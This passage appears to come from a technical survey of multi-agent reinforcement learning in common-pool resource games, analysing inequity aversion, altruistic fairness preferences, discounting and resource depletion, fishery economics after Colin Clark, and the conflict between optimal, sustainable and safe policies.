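Inducing restraint in the model pool requires a smaller β than inducing generosity. At γ = 0.8, a lone raider gets 60 and leaves the others with 10 each, so its score is 60 − 50β, compared with 50 for restraint. A β of 0.2 is enough to deter raiding. But aversion to being behind strengthens the fear motive. With α = 5, an agent that takes only 10 while another takes 60 scores −52.5. If all five agents empty the pool equally fast, they incur no penalty, as with a 45° target for social value orientation.

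### Levelling down

The poor agents' preference for nothing is an extreme form of a problem that philosophers have long debated. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1991) discusses the levelling-down objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. Anyone who holds this view must say that a change from (30, 5, 5, 5, 5) to (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) is an improvement in one respect, although it takes 25 units from one agent and gives nothing to the others.

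Moderate egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several, and that levelling down always makes things worse overall because the loss outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) finds this reply insufficient because a moral theory can imply acceptable overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. He finds it implausible that a loss for some people, with no gain for anyone, could make an outcome better in any way.

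Larry Temkin resists the objection in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, arguing that it depends on the assumption that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people would reject that assumption in other cases. For instance, it seems bad in one respect if the wicked fare better than the saintly, even if correcting this would benefit nobody.

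Parfit's alternative was the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view doesn't depend on comparisons between people, so under it, a change is never an improvement if it harms some people and benefits no one. Nash welfare fits this view as long as all returns are positive, because it rises whenever anyone gains, and a gain of a given size raises it most when it goes to the poorest agent.

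The moderate reply does not apply to an agent with α = 5, which prefers levelling down overall and would even give up its own 5 units to bring it about. Hughes and colleagues observed a mild version of this in a small two-player game. Each agent had its own room of apples, one with twice as many as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples. Agents averse to being behind pressed it, although they gained no apples. In another version of the game, agents averse to being ahead gave away apples from their own supply.

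A designer could still defend the penalty as a deterrent. If the threat of retaliation stops agents from pulling ahead, the others may seldom need to retaliate. Whether this works depends on how much the agents destroy in practice.

### Smoothed rewards and a small β

The Fehr–Schmidt formula applies to a single round of payoffs. In a grid game, agents eat apples at different moments, so a comparison at any one step would show mostly noise. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a trace, a running sum of its rewards in which older rewards fade:

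eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the traces fade. At every step, an agent receives its actual reward minus the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties, calculated from the traces. Each agent can see all the agents' traces.

This makes β much more powerful than it looks. Suppose an agent is ahead of all the others, stays ahead, and eats one more apple. Its trace rises by 1, and after k steps (γλ)ᵏ of that is left. The agent pays β times the remainder at every step, and discounting multiplies each payment by γᵏ. The total cost of the apple is

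β(1 + γ²λ + (γ²λ)² + …) = β/(1 − γ²λ)

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) used γ = 0.99, λ = 0.9 and β = 0.05 in Harvest. With these settings, an agent that stays ahead loses 0.05/0.118, or about 42 per cent, of the value of each apple. This is well above the 20 per cent that deters a raid in the model pool.

The same multiplication applies to α. With five agents, α = 5, and the same γ and λ, each apple a rival eats lowers an agent's reward by about 10.6 if the agent stays behind that rival, so the agent gains far more by stopping the rival from eating an apple than by eating one itself.

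The trace also decays quickly. At these settings, an apple loses half its weight in about six steps, so the penalty depends on how fast agents have been eating recently and hardly at all on their totals for the episode. An agent that ate well for 500 steps and then went to clean the river would soon count as poor.

### Cleaning and fining in 2018

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm in which many copies of each agent gather experience in parallel. In both Clean Up and Harvest, agents could fire a beam that fined another agent 50 at a cost of 1 to themselves. (In the game by Perolat and colleagues, the beam imposed a time-out instead.)

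The two kinds of aversion helped in different games. In Clean Up, groups of agents averse to being ahead collected much more than selfish agents, because two of the five took up cleaning and kept at it. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to shrink its lead, since it makes apples grow for the others to eat. Aversion to being behind did not help, presumably because fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

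In Harvest, aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. The researchers explain that who is ahead depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly, so the penalty is a noisy guide to good behaviour. Aversion to being behind helped much more, and it was enough for one agent in the group of five to have it. That agent fined others that took too many apples, which taught them to hold back.

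However, the fines sharply reduced the group's total reward. An agent may still impose them because doing so can raise its own score. Suppose the harvests are again (30, 5, 5, 5, 5) and one poor agent fines the rich one. The rich agent falls to −20 and the agent that fined it falls to 4. The fining agent's score rises from −26.25 to about 0, while the group's total falls from 50 to −1. This levelling down also occurred in the Harvest experiments, where the agents ate far more apples than selfish agents did, but fines cancelled a large part of the gain. Hughes and colleagues call this way of cooperating grossly inefficient and point out that people in laboratory experiments waste resources similarly.

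Aversion to being ahead avoided this waste but was easy to exploit. An agent without it could leave the cleaning to agents that had it, so the aversion worked only if most of the group shared it.

The researchers also delayed the penalties, and the benefit disappeared in both games, which supports their explanation of why inequity aversion helps. The damage from overharvesting or neglecting the river appears late and is hard for learning algorithms to connect to its cause. The inequality appears at once, so a penalty on it works as an early warning. On this account, the penalty helped because it coincided with the harmful behaviour, and the agents did not need to value equality for its own sake. The penalty and the harmful behaviour will not coincide in every environment.

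### Estimating what the others earn

Inequity aversion requires agents to know one another's rewards, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but harder elsewhere. For example, manufacturers of autonomous vehicles have no reason to share their vehicles' rewards with one another. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents could do without this information.

During training, each of their agents sees what the others observe and do, but receives only its own reward. It learns a model that predicts its reward from its own experience, then applies the model to the others' experience to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The researchers call these estimates self-referenced and use them instead of the true rewards in the traces.

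An optional look-ahead adds the future return the agent would expect in the other agent's position. This matters in Clean Up, where an agent that has just cleaned the river has a low trace but can soon expect apples.

The researchers compared inequity aversion with social value orientation and with a benevolent preference, which rewards an agent in proportion to the others' average trace. They also tried using estimates of how well things went for the others either in the reward itself or in the policy update. In the policy update, the estimates change how strongly the algorithm reinforces an action without changing the agent's reward.

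All agents learned independently with PPO. The main experiments had five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest, with 1,000-step episodes and a view of the whole map. The researchers chose settings on three random seeds, once for a high total and once for high Nash welfare. They then trained each chosen setting from scratch on eight new seeds and did not revise their choices afterwards. These are averages over the eight seeds for settings chosen for a high total:

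| Preference | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

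In Clean Up, the most productive of these teams split into eaters and cleaners. Its richest agent ate a third of the 1,530 apples and cleaned almost nothing. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing throughout training. The inequity-averse agents that estimated rewards collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each ate about a fifth of them. They also shared the cleaning fairly evenly, with the two poorest doing 51 per cent of it, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split.

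The loss in output is small relative to the variation between seeds, so it may be due to chance. The poorest agent's gain, from 0 to 252 apples, is far too large to be chance. Nash welfare is also higher for the inequity-averse team, at 270 compared with 70 for the benevolent team.

Agents that estimated others' rewards did better than agents that saw the true rewards. The researchers suggest that true rewards make a cleaner look too far behind. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw true rewards stopped eating altogether, so the selection procedure settled on a weak penalty. But only the estimating agents had look-ahead, which counts the apples that a cleaner can expect. It roughly doubled their total, and without it they would apparently have collected less than the agents with true rewards. The advantage therefore seems to come from look-ahead rather than from using estimates.

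The look-ahead also works poorly when agents can see only part of the map. With a 15-by-15 window, inequity-averse agents using the look-ahead collected nothing in Clean Up unless they also had a memory, which raised the total to about 400. The reward estimates were still accurate, and agents given the true rewards failed in the same way with the look-ahead but collected 573 without it. Under a restricted view, an agent has to judge another's prospects from a part of the map it may not know, and it then reacts to differences in prospects that do not exist.

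The estimates alone did not make benevolent teams fairer either. When the estimates were used in the reward instead of the policy update, the team collected 1,512 apples and its poorest agent again ended with nothing. Inequity aversion worked better in the reward. In the policy update, an agent is never penalised for being ahead, so it has no reason to avoid getting ahead, and the Clean Up total was only 590.

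### The collapse in Commons Harvest

In Commons Harvest, the total for inequity-averse agents with true rewards was −1,935. Apples cannot produce a negative total, so the agents must have been fining one another. Each hit subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's.

The average describes a typical run poorly. Its 95 per cent interval is ±4,576, as one would expect if seven runs ended near zero and one near −15,500. That split would fit the researchers' description of agents that either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Even a result near zero is a failure, because agents with no social preference collected 211.

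This reverses the 2018 finding that aversion to being behind was the preference that helped in Harvest. The newer experiments used a different learning algorithm, a different map and seven agents instead of five, any of which might matter. Group size is a plausible cause, because more agents mean more rivals to be behind. In Clean Up too, the total for inequity-averse agents with true rewards fell from 820 with three agents to 345 with seven. The estimating agents did better with seven, collecting 1,006, but in Harvest with nine agents their total also collapsed, to −5,735.

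With seven agents in Harvest, the estimating agents avoided the fights, mainly because the selection procedure had given them a weaker penalty for being behind, but they did little to conserve the apples. On average they ate their apples at step 77 of 1,000, compared with step 46 for agents with no social preference. The average was step 195 for benevolent agents, with either true or estimated rewards, and step 349 for agents with social value orientation and true rewards. Harvesting evenly over the whole episode would give an average of about 500, so even the best of these groups took most of its apples early.

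In the benevolent team with true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. Nash welfare is not a reliable sign of cooperation in this game either, because its highest value, 42, came from a control group whose agents had only their own rewards rescaled and ignored the others.

### Taking turns across episodes

Traces restart with each episode, so they cannot show when the same agent does the unpleasant work in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues examined this problem in the game Escape Room. At each step, five agents choose between waiting, pulling a lever and standing at a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1. If at least three agents pull at once, the door opens and every agent standing there gets 10. The best possible total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door.

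Selfish agents never learned to pull. Inequity-averse agents reached 17, whether they saw true rewards or estimated them. However, the same three agents pulled in every episode and lost 1 each time.

The researchers then gave each agent a running average of every agent's estimated return over roughly the last 100 episodes. An agent whose average was higher than the others' received less credit for its gains. In the inequity-averse team with estimated rewards, all five agents shared the two places at the door on all eight seeds. The poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, while the total fell from 17 to 13.1.

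That loss comes from poor coordination. At the first step of an episode, each agent pulled with a probability of about 0.35, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three pull is then

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18

and the observed frequency was also 18 per cent. In a separate test on benevolent agents, showing them their own place in the ledger or replacing the private ledgers with a shared, accurate one made little difference. They already knew well enough who had paid in the past. What they lacked was a way to agree on who should pay next.

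### Agents that cannot earn the same

In all these experiments, agents received the same reward for the same event. If some agents receive less reward for identical behaviour, a penalty on raw differences in reward can punish cooperation. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years whatever happens because of a prior conviction. If that prisoner betrays a loyal partner, he serves five years and the partner three, so the betrayer seems to be the one making the sacrifice if only their sentences are compared.

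In one experiment, ten agents trained in Harvest, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind, accumulated large penalties and eventually stopped moving. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Their harvest lasted well into the episode, so an evaluator who looked only at their sustainability score would have judged the result a success.

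A penalty based on social value orientation that aimed for equal rewards produced another problem. High-reward agents spent more time knocked out than low-reward agents, although both types fired their beams equally often. The low-reward agents were apparently targeting the high-reward ones, since knocking out a richer agent also narrows the reward gap.

The proposed remedy is to compare each agent with its own range. An agent's trace becomes

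(current trace − lowest trace so far) / (highest trace so far − lowest trace so far)

so that 0 is the worst it has done and 1 the best. The researchers also gave larger penalty weights to agents with more influence or higher rewards, and let agents pass on estimates of one another's traces, so that nobody needed to see the whole map. Both types then stayed active and fired less. Since the researchers introduced all three changes together, their separate effects are unclear.

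Normalising can hide large differences in reward. An agent that has never done well has a narrow range, so a single apple can put it at the top of that range. By design, the method treats two agents as equal when each is at its personal best, even if one earns three times as much as the other. That is reasonable for detecting defection, but much less so for helping agents that start with a disadvantage.

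Mohamed and colleagues tried a milder asymmetry in Clean Up, where two of the five agents got 2 per apple instead of 1. Under every preference, both types ate about the same number of apples, so the high-value agents earned roughly twice the return. Agents that could see this difference in true rewards did nothing to correct it. The researchers used only a weak penalty for being ahead, so a stronger one might have had more effect.

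### Combining altruism with fairness

A penalty on gaps gives an agent no reason to want the others to do well, except when it is ahead of them. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, posted in 2026 although its manuscript dates from 2022, adds such a reason. With two agents, its method, AFP (altruistic and fairness preference), gives agent i the objective

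uᵢ = (w · Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − w) · Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where w is the weight on its own return. This is the generalised mean from the previous section, with ρ in place of p, except that each agent applies its own weights. A lower ρ again means more concern for the lower return. The returns are those from the current step onwards, so an agent gets credit for apples that its cleaning will produce later.

Under AFP, unlike under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a higher return for either agent always counts as better, at least while returns are positive. An agent therefore never gains by destroying its partner's harvest. The researchers consider it a limitation that AFP agents tend not to punish free riders.

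The best settings made agents surprisingly selfless. In Clean Up, w was 0.3 and ρ was 0.2, so each agent gave its partner's return more than twice the weight of its own. An agent dividing a fixed total would give its partner about 2.9 times what it kept. Because each agent favours the other, the result can be an even split, though neither agent prefers an even split.

The researchers ran each method ten times with two agents in a version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam failed half the time. In the table, an equality of 0 means one agent got everything.

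| Training objective | Apples per 1,000 steps | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | 310 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Common reward | 180 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Own reward | 120 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |

Inequity-averse agents achieved fairly equal returns mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner. With AFP, both agents usually cleaned, which produced more apples to share. When the beam worked normally, both cleaned in only 6 of 10 AFP runs, so AFP's advantage depends partly on cleaning being too much work for one agent.

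Putting more weight on the partner's return led to more cleaning, while lowering ρ spread the work and the apples more evenly but barely changed the total amount of cleaning. Too much altruism reduced equality, which fell sharply when w was very small.

In Harvest, AFP agents collected 720 apples per episode, compared with 580 under a common reward, 490 for selfish agents and 430 under inequity aversion. The comparison used only one random seed, so the ranking is tentative. Altruism again seemed to matter most. With enough weight on the partner's return, the agents no longer learned to overharvest. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no noticeable difference, and even ρ = −10 prevented only part of the decline. The selfish pair, which stripped the map, had the most equal returns, with an equality of 0.99.

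## When maximising welfare uses up the resource

Designers use most of the rewards described so far to stop agents from competing for the resource. But even when every agent wants the highest group total, the group can still do best by using up the resource. Whether it does depends on how much the group values future harvests and on when harvesting ends.

### The group's own threshold

Suppose the five agents in the model pool act as one and maximise their total harvest, discounted by a factor γ per round. Taking 50 units a round forever is worth 50/(1 − γ), and emptying the pool at once is worth 100. The two are equal at γ = 0.5, so the group empties the pool if γ is below 0.5.

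The group cannot do better by leaving some number of units between 0 and 50. Each unit left in the pool becomes two in the next round, which are worth 2γ now, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is below 0.5, that is less than the 1 the group gets by taking the unit now, so it takes every unit. If γ is above 0.5, the group leaves exactly 50 units, because they double to 100, the most the pool can hold.

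| Discount factor per round | Group: restraint | Group: emptying the pool | One agent, others restrained: restraint | One agent, others restrained: raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 83 | 100 | 17 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 100 | 33 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

Between 0.5 and 5/6, the group gains from restraint while a single agent gains from raiding. A better welfare function can prevent depletion caused by greed only in this range. Above 5/6, a selfish agent already does best by holding back if the others do, so a shared objective can help only by removing the fear motive.

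When γ is below 0.5, the choice of welfare function makes no difference. At γ = 0.4, emptying the pool gives each agent 20 units, while restraint gives each a discounted total of 16.7. The utilitarian sum, Nash welfare, the generalised Gini functions and maximin therefore all rank emptying the pool above restraint.

A discount factor of 0.99 per step, common in the grid games, compounds to less than the threshold of 0.5 after 69 steps. A team with that discount factor has no reason to conserve a stock that takes longer than that to double.

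Some spots in Commons Harvest refill that slowly. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot beside one remaining apple refills with probability 0.005 per step. If the team picks each new apple at once, the spot's future apples have a total discounted value of 0.005 × 0.99/0.01, or about half an apple. So even a perfectly cooperative team should eat a patch's last apple if there is only one empty spot beside it, but should leave the apple if there are three. Some of the depletion in these games may therefore be optimal for the agents' objective, and better cooperation would not prevent it.

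### A known last round

Even a group that does not discount future rewards empties the pool if it knows when harvesting will stop. Over 12 rounds, a group that takes 50 units every round collects 600. If it instead takes all 100 remaining units in the last round, it collects 650. No plan does better, because the group can harvest at most the initial 100 units plus 50 units of regrowth after each of the first 11 rounds.

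Emptying the pool in the last round yields the same 50 extra units for any number of rounds. They add about 8 per cent to the total over 12 rounds and 0.1 per cent over 1,000, so a longer episode makes emptying the pool less important but never unprofitable. A united group waits for the last round, because emptying the pool in round 11 of 12 would leave it with a total of only 600. Selfish agents who expect the pool to be emptied at the end have reason to start earlier.

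Suppose instead that the ending is uncertain and the game stops after each round with probability 1/12, so that it still lasts 12 rounds on average. The chance of continuing, 11/12, acts as a discount factor of about 0.92. This is above both the group's threshold and 5/6, so the group conserves the pool for as long as the game lasts.

Grid-game episodes also usually have a fixed length, so apples left unharvested at the last step add nothing to any of the welfare functions. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left may not exploit this fully, but it still gets no reward for leaving a healthy stock behind.

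### Clark's fishery owner

Economists had a similar argument about fisheries. In Gordon's open fishery, no boat bears the whole loss from depletion, but a single owner would. Crutchfield and Zellner concluded in 1962 that such an owner would never fish a stock below the level that gives the largest lasting catch, however heavily the owner discounted the future. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that an owner who maximises profit might drive the stock to extinction. His best-known case was the blue whale, whose population grows slowly compared with the return on other investments. A team with a common reward is in the same position as Clark's owner.

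Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, set out the reasoning with a standard model of fish growth. A stock of x grows by rx(1 − x/G) a year, where r is its growth rate when small and G is the largest stock the sea supports. If catching a fish costs the same however many are left, the most profitable stock satisfies

r(1 − 2x/G) = i

where i is the owner's yearly discount rate, so that γ = 1/(1 + i). The left side is the extra growth from leaving one more fish in the water. When it is below i, the owner earns more by selling the fish and investing the money.

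Solving for x gives

x = (G/2)(1 − i/r)

A stock of G/2 gives the largest sustainable catch, but an owner with any positive discount rate keeps a smaller stock. With a growth rate r of 10 per cent and a discount rate i of 5 per cent, the owner keeps the stock at a quarter of G. If i exceeds 10 per cent, no positive stock satisfies the equation, and the owner maximises profit by fishing the stock to extinction, provided the last fish still sells for more than it costs to catch.

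The same rule holds in the model pool. Stock left behind grows by 100 per cent a round, and γ below 0.5 means a discount rate above 100 per cent. According to Munro and Sumaila, Clark's more rigorous condition was i > 2r. The higher threshold probably allows for fishing costs, because a larger stock can make fishing cheaper, which gives the owner another reason to keep it.

### When the last fish costs too much

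Whether an owner fishes a stock to extinction depends largely on how fishing costs change as the stock shrinks. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, points out that if these costs rise without limit, the next fish eventually costs more to catch than it sells for, and the owner stops. This is plausible for fish scattered across an ocean, but less so for species that gather in schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, because a boat's catch may stay high even as the stock runs out. Agents give up nothing to take the last unit in the model pool and only have to walk a short way for it in the grid games, so the resource has little protection of this kind.

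Rising costs may also stop fishing too late. If a species needs a minimum population to survive and fishing is still profitable below that level, the species dies out even though catching the last fish would lose money.

*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) proves that when a resource has a minimum viable population, extinction can be the most profitable plan at any discount rate if the starting stock is close enough to that minimum. The stock grows so slowly there that the owner would wait too long for a worthwhile catch. If there is no minimum and each extra unit of harvest brings a smaller benefit, a large starting stock may be safe from extinction even when the discount rate exceeds the growth rate.

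The first of these results also appears in a variant of the model pool where only the stock above 5 units doubles. A group with γ = 0.6 that starts from 100 units can take 47.5 a round forever. Those harvests have a present value of about 119 units, more than the 100 it would get by taking everything at once, so the group conserves the pool. If the same group starts from 6 units, an untouched pool grows to 7, 9, 13, 21, 37 and 69 units in successive rounds. The later harvests have a present value of only about 4 units, so the group does better to take the 6 now. If a designer introduces a common reward after selfish agents have depleted the stock, the group could therefore cooperate to use up what is left.

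Researchers still dispute how often real fisheries meet Clark's conditions. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn contradicted him, arguing that maximising profit would conserve fish, according to a University of Washington report on their study, *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007). Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* that the fear of extinction under private ownership is not baseless.

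Part of this dispute concerned the equation for the catch,

h = qEᵃxᵇ

where E is fishing effort, x is the stock and q is a constant. In the model of Grafton and his co-authors, Clark showed, extinction is never optimal if a + b is greater than 1, leaving aside any minimum viable population. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it optimal. Munro and Sumaila, who were Clark's co-authors, report that the estimates by Grafton's team for one fishery add up to exactly 1. That puts it among the cases where extinction is possible, though it does not mean that actual prices and discount rates would lead there.

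### Counting later rounds differently

A designer can also change how much weight the objective gives the future. *Intergenerational Equity with Individual Impatience in an OLG Model* (2013) separates a person's impatience within a lifetime from the discount applied between generations. This answers the common objection that giving every generation equal weight overrides the preferences of impatient people. In the paper's model, only the discount between generations affects the best path of total consumption. A designer can similarly train agents with whatever discount factor γ helps them learn, then evaluate the results with a different one.

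In 1974, Robert Solow dropped discounting and applied Rawls's maximin rule to generations. Under this rule, the best plan is the one whose worst-off generation consumes the most. If each round of the model pool is a generation and the pool starts full, every generation takes 50 and the stock lasts forever.

The main objection, which Solow recognised, is that the rule makes every generation's share depend on the initial stock. Suppose the pool starts with only 20 units. Maximin gives every generation 10, because the remaining 10 double back to 20. If the first three generations took 5 each, the fourth could take 40 and every later one 50. Maximin rules this out because the smallest share would fall from 10 to 5. Rawls did not apply the difference principle between generations, partly because it would allow too little saving. He proposed a separate principle of just savings, under which each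 generation saves what it could reasonably expect earlier ones to have saved, until just institutions are secure.

Solow's rule doesn't remove the horizon effect either. If there are exactly 12 generations and the pool starts full, each can take 50 + 50/4095 units, or about 50.01. The stock falls slowly at first, then faster, and the twelfth generation takes all that is left. This scores higher under maximin than 50 each, so following the rule uses up the pool for a gain of about a hundredth of a unit per generation.

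Graciela Chichilnisky proposed an alternative in 1996 that values both the near future and the very distant one. For harvests h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, it maximises

θ(h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …) + (1 − θ) × (long-run harvest per round)

where θ lies between 0 and 1. The discounted sum keeps the far future from deciding everything, and the second term keeps the present from doing so. At γ = 0.4, emptying the pool scores 100θ, while permanent restraint scores 83.3θ + 50(1 − θ). Restraint therefore wins if the long-run term has at least a quarter of the weight.

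A best plan may not exist once the group considers more than these two. The group could take 95 units and leave 5, the smallest stock that survives. The pool would grow back to 10, and the group could take 5 a round for a while before letting the stock recover to 100. Any such plan eventually yields 50 a round, so the long-run term is always the same. But each extra round of delay raises the discounted sum. Starting the recovery from 10 units is worth about 4.1, while taking 5 for one more round first is worth about 6.6. If the group delays forever, however, the long-run harvest stays at 5.

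### Optimal, sustainable and safe

In the model pool, a group knows exactly what will destroy the stock. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) instead studies a decision-maker who risks a collapse that may later reverse. The environment in its model has two states, prosperous and degraded. The model has only one agent because the paper is not concerned with fairness between people alive at the same time.

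In each step the agent puts either low or high pressure on the environment. In the prosperous state, low pressure earns a reward of r_l and keeps the environment prosperous. High pressure earns a larger reward, r_h, but with probability δ the environment collapses and the agent earns nothing in that step. The agent also earns nothing in the degraded state. From there, the environment recovers with probability ρ per step if the pressure is low and stays degraded if it is high.

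The researchers compare a cautious policy, which always uses low pressure, with a risky one, which uses high pressure in the prosperous state and low pressure in the degraded state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward from there on, scaled so that a steady reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. They then define three tests:

- A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in either state.
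- It is sustainable if every state the agent eventually visits has a value of at least r_min, a minimum that the designer or society chooses.
- It is safe if every state the agent eventually visits is the prosperous one.

The risky policy is never safe because it eventually causes a collapse. The cautious policy is always safe, and it is sustainable whenever r_l is at least r_min.

"Sustainable" has an unusual meaning here, because the value of the degraded state includes the rewards expected after recovery. With ρ = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and r_l at half of r_h, the degraded state under the risky policy is worth 0.14 of r_h to an impatient agent (γ = 0.5) and 0.44 of r_h to a patient one (γ = 0.9). If r_min is 0.3 of r_h, the risky policy therefore counts as sustainable only for the patient agent, although the environment collapses equally often in both cases. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that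 their definition resembles weak sustainability, the view that other gains can make up for damage to nature.

### A risky policy that pays without discounting

With no discounting, a policy's value is its average reward over the long run. Under the risky policy, the environment is prosperous for a fraction ρ/(δ + ρ) of the time, and each step there earns (1 − δ)r_h on average. The risky policy is therefore optimal if

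(1 − δ) · ρ/(δ + ρ) · r_h ≥ r_l

With ρ = 0.2 and r_l = r_h/2, this becomes 0.2(1 − δ) ≥ 0.5(δ + 0.2), or δ ≤ 1/7. The general condition in the Methods of Barfuss and colleagues gives the same bound when γ = 1.

At δ = 0.1, the environment spends a third of its time degraded, yet the risky policy earns 0.6 of r_h on average, compared with 0.5 for the cautious one. Taking a collapse probability on either side of 1/7 and two possible minimums is enough to produce every combination of the three tests:

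| Collapse probability and policy | Average reward, as a share of r_h | Optimal | Safe | Sustainable if r_min is 0.3 | Sustainable if r_min is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, risky | 0.6 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 0.1, cautious | 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.2, risky | 0.4 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 0.2, cautious | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All eight combinations remain at γ = 1, so the conflicts that Barfuss and colleagues found do not come only from discounting. Patience does narrow the range of collapse probabilities at which the risky policy is optimal. In this example, the top of that range falls from 0.5 for an agent that ignores the future to 0.19 at γ = 0.9 and 0.14 at γ = 1.

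However, the optimal and safe policies conflict at γ = 1 only if the resource can recover after a collapse. If collapse is permanent, as in the model pool, ρ is 0 and an agent that does not discount always prefers the cautious policy. But even slight discounting brings the conflict back. At γ = 0.99, with r_l half of r_h, the risky policy is optimal as long as the chance of permanent collapse is below about 1 per cent per step, even though collapse is certain in the long run.

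### How often the three tests agree

Barfuss and colleagues also varied all five parameters (the two probabilities, the discount factor and the two reward ratios) evenly between 0 and 1, and measured how much of the parameter space each combination of test results filled. The largest region was where a policy is not optimal, sustainable or safe, and the second largest was where it is all three. Together they fill roughly 45 per cent of the space. In the third largest region, which is also the largest where the tests disagree, the risky policy is optimal but neither sustainable nor safe.

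The 45 per cent includes policies that fail every test, so it is not the chance that maximising welfare turns out well. It also assumes that all parameter values are equally likely, which may not hold for a real resource. The more useful finding is that a designer cannot assume a policy that passes one test will pass another.

For real systems, the researchers set γ between 0.95 and 0.99 per year and estimated the probabilities from how long each system tends to stay in one state.

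| System | Typical time to collapse | Typical time to recover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 30 to 50 years | Recovery probability close to zero | Near the boundary between agreement and conflict |
| Fisheries | About 20 years | About 50 years | Unclear |
| Farmland | About 100 years | About 300 years | Risky policy probably optimal, but neither sustainable nor safe |

For the climate, at the middle of the researchers' parameter ranges, caution is optimal if the typical time to collapse is shorter than about 33 years, which corresponds to a collapse probability of about 3 per cent a year. If collapse is further off, maximising discounted welfare favours the risky policy, because the loss is too far in the future. The researchers present these results as illustrations, and a single tipping point is a crude picture of the climate.

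The fisheries case also shows a weakness of averaging over time. A risky policy might be optimal on average if the fishery eventually recovers, but fishers cannot live without income until then, and Barfuss and colleagues expect them to leave.

Their result led Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, to look for policies that stay within environmental and economic limits. They trained a single decision-maker in two simplified models of the world's climate and economy, and it found such policies by timing carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. (Ways of building limits of this kind into the rewards of many agents come in the next section.)

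### From one decision-maker to many

Barfuss, Donges and others studied groups in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020). They found that greater concern for the future can turn a tragedy of the commons into a coordination problem if the collapse is severe enough and far enough off. It can even produce a game in which each agent does best to cooperate whatever the others do. Under other conditions, strong concern for the future is not enough. The model pool becomes only a coordination problem, because above 5/6 an agent still gains by grabbing when it expects another to empty the pool.

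Agents may fail to learn to coordinate even when they are able to. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, derived equations for how several agents' behaviour changes as they learn in an environment that changes with their actions. They assumed that the agents gather unlimited experience between updates, which removes the noise from learning. In examples with two agents and two states, behaviour sometimes settled, sometimes cycled and sometimes became chaotic. Persistent swings in a group's harvest therefore need not come from noisy data or too little training.

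*Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (Barfuss and Mann, 2022) extended the method to agents that only partly observe the state of the environment. A single agent harvesting a renewable resource could learn a better policy, and learn it faster, when it observed less. Partial observation also helped agents cooperate in some social dilemmas. Agents with partial observation often needed more exploration and less weight on future rewards to reach the good outcomes. In other cases, partial observation caused "catastrophic limit cycles".

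Neither method covers environments with a state that agents can never leave, so they can describe a fishery that collapses and recovers but not one that collapses permanently.

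## Protecting the stock with bonuses, penalties and limits

When emptying the pool maximises everyone's welfare, better cooperation cannot save it. In the model pool this happens at γ = 0.4, where even a united group prefers emptying the pool, worth 100 units, to restraint, worth 83.3. The designer then has to protect the stock directly. A stock constraint does this by keeping the stock from falling below a set level, even when a lower stock would give higher welfare. In the model pool, a natural floor is 50 units left after each harvest, because 50 units double back to 100.

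### Paying for a high stock

The simplest method is a bonus. Suppose the group receives b for every unit it leaves in the pool, up to 50 units. Restraint is then worth 83.3(1 + b), so it is worth more than emptying the pool when b is above 0.2.

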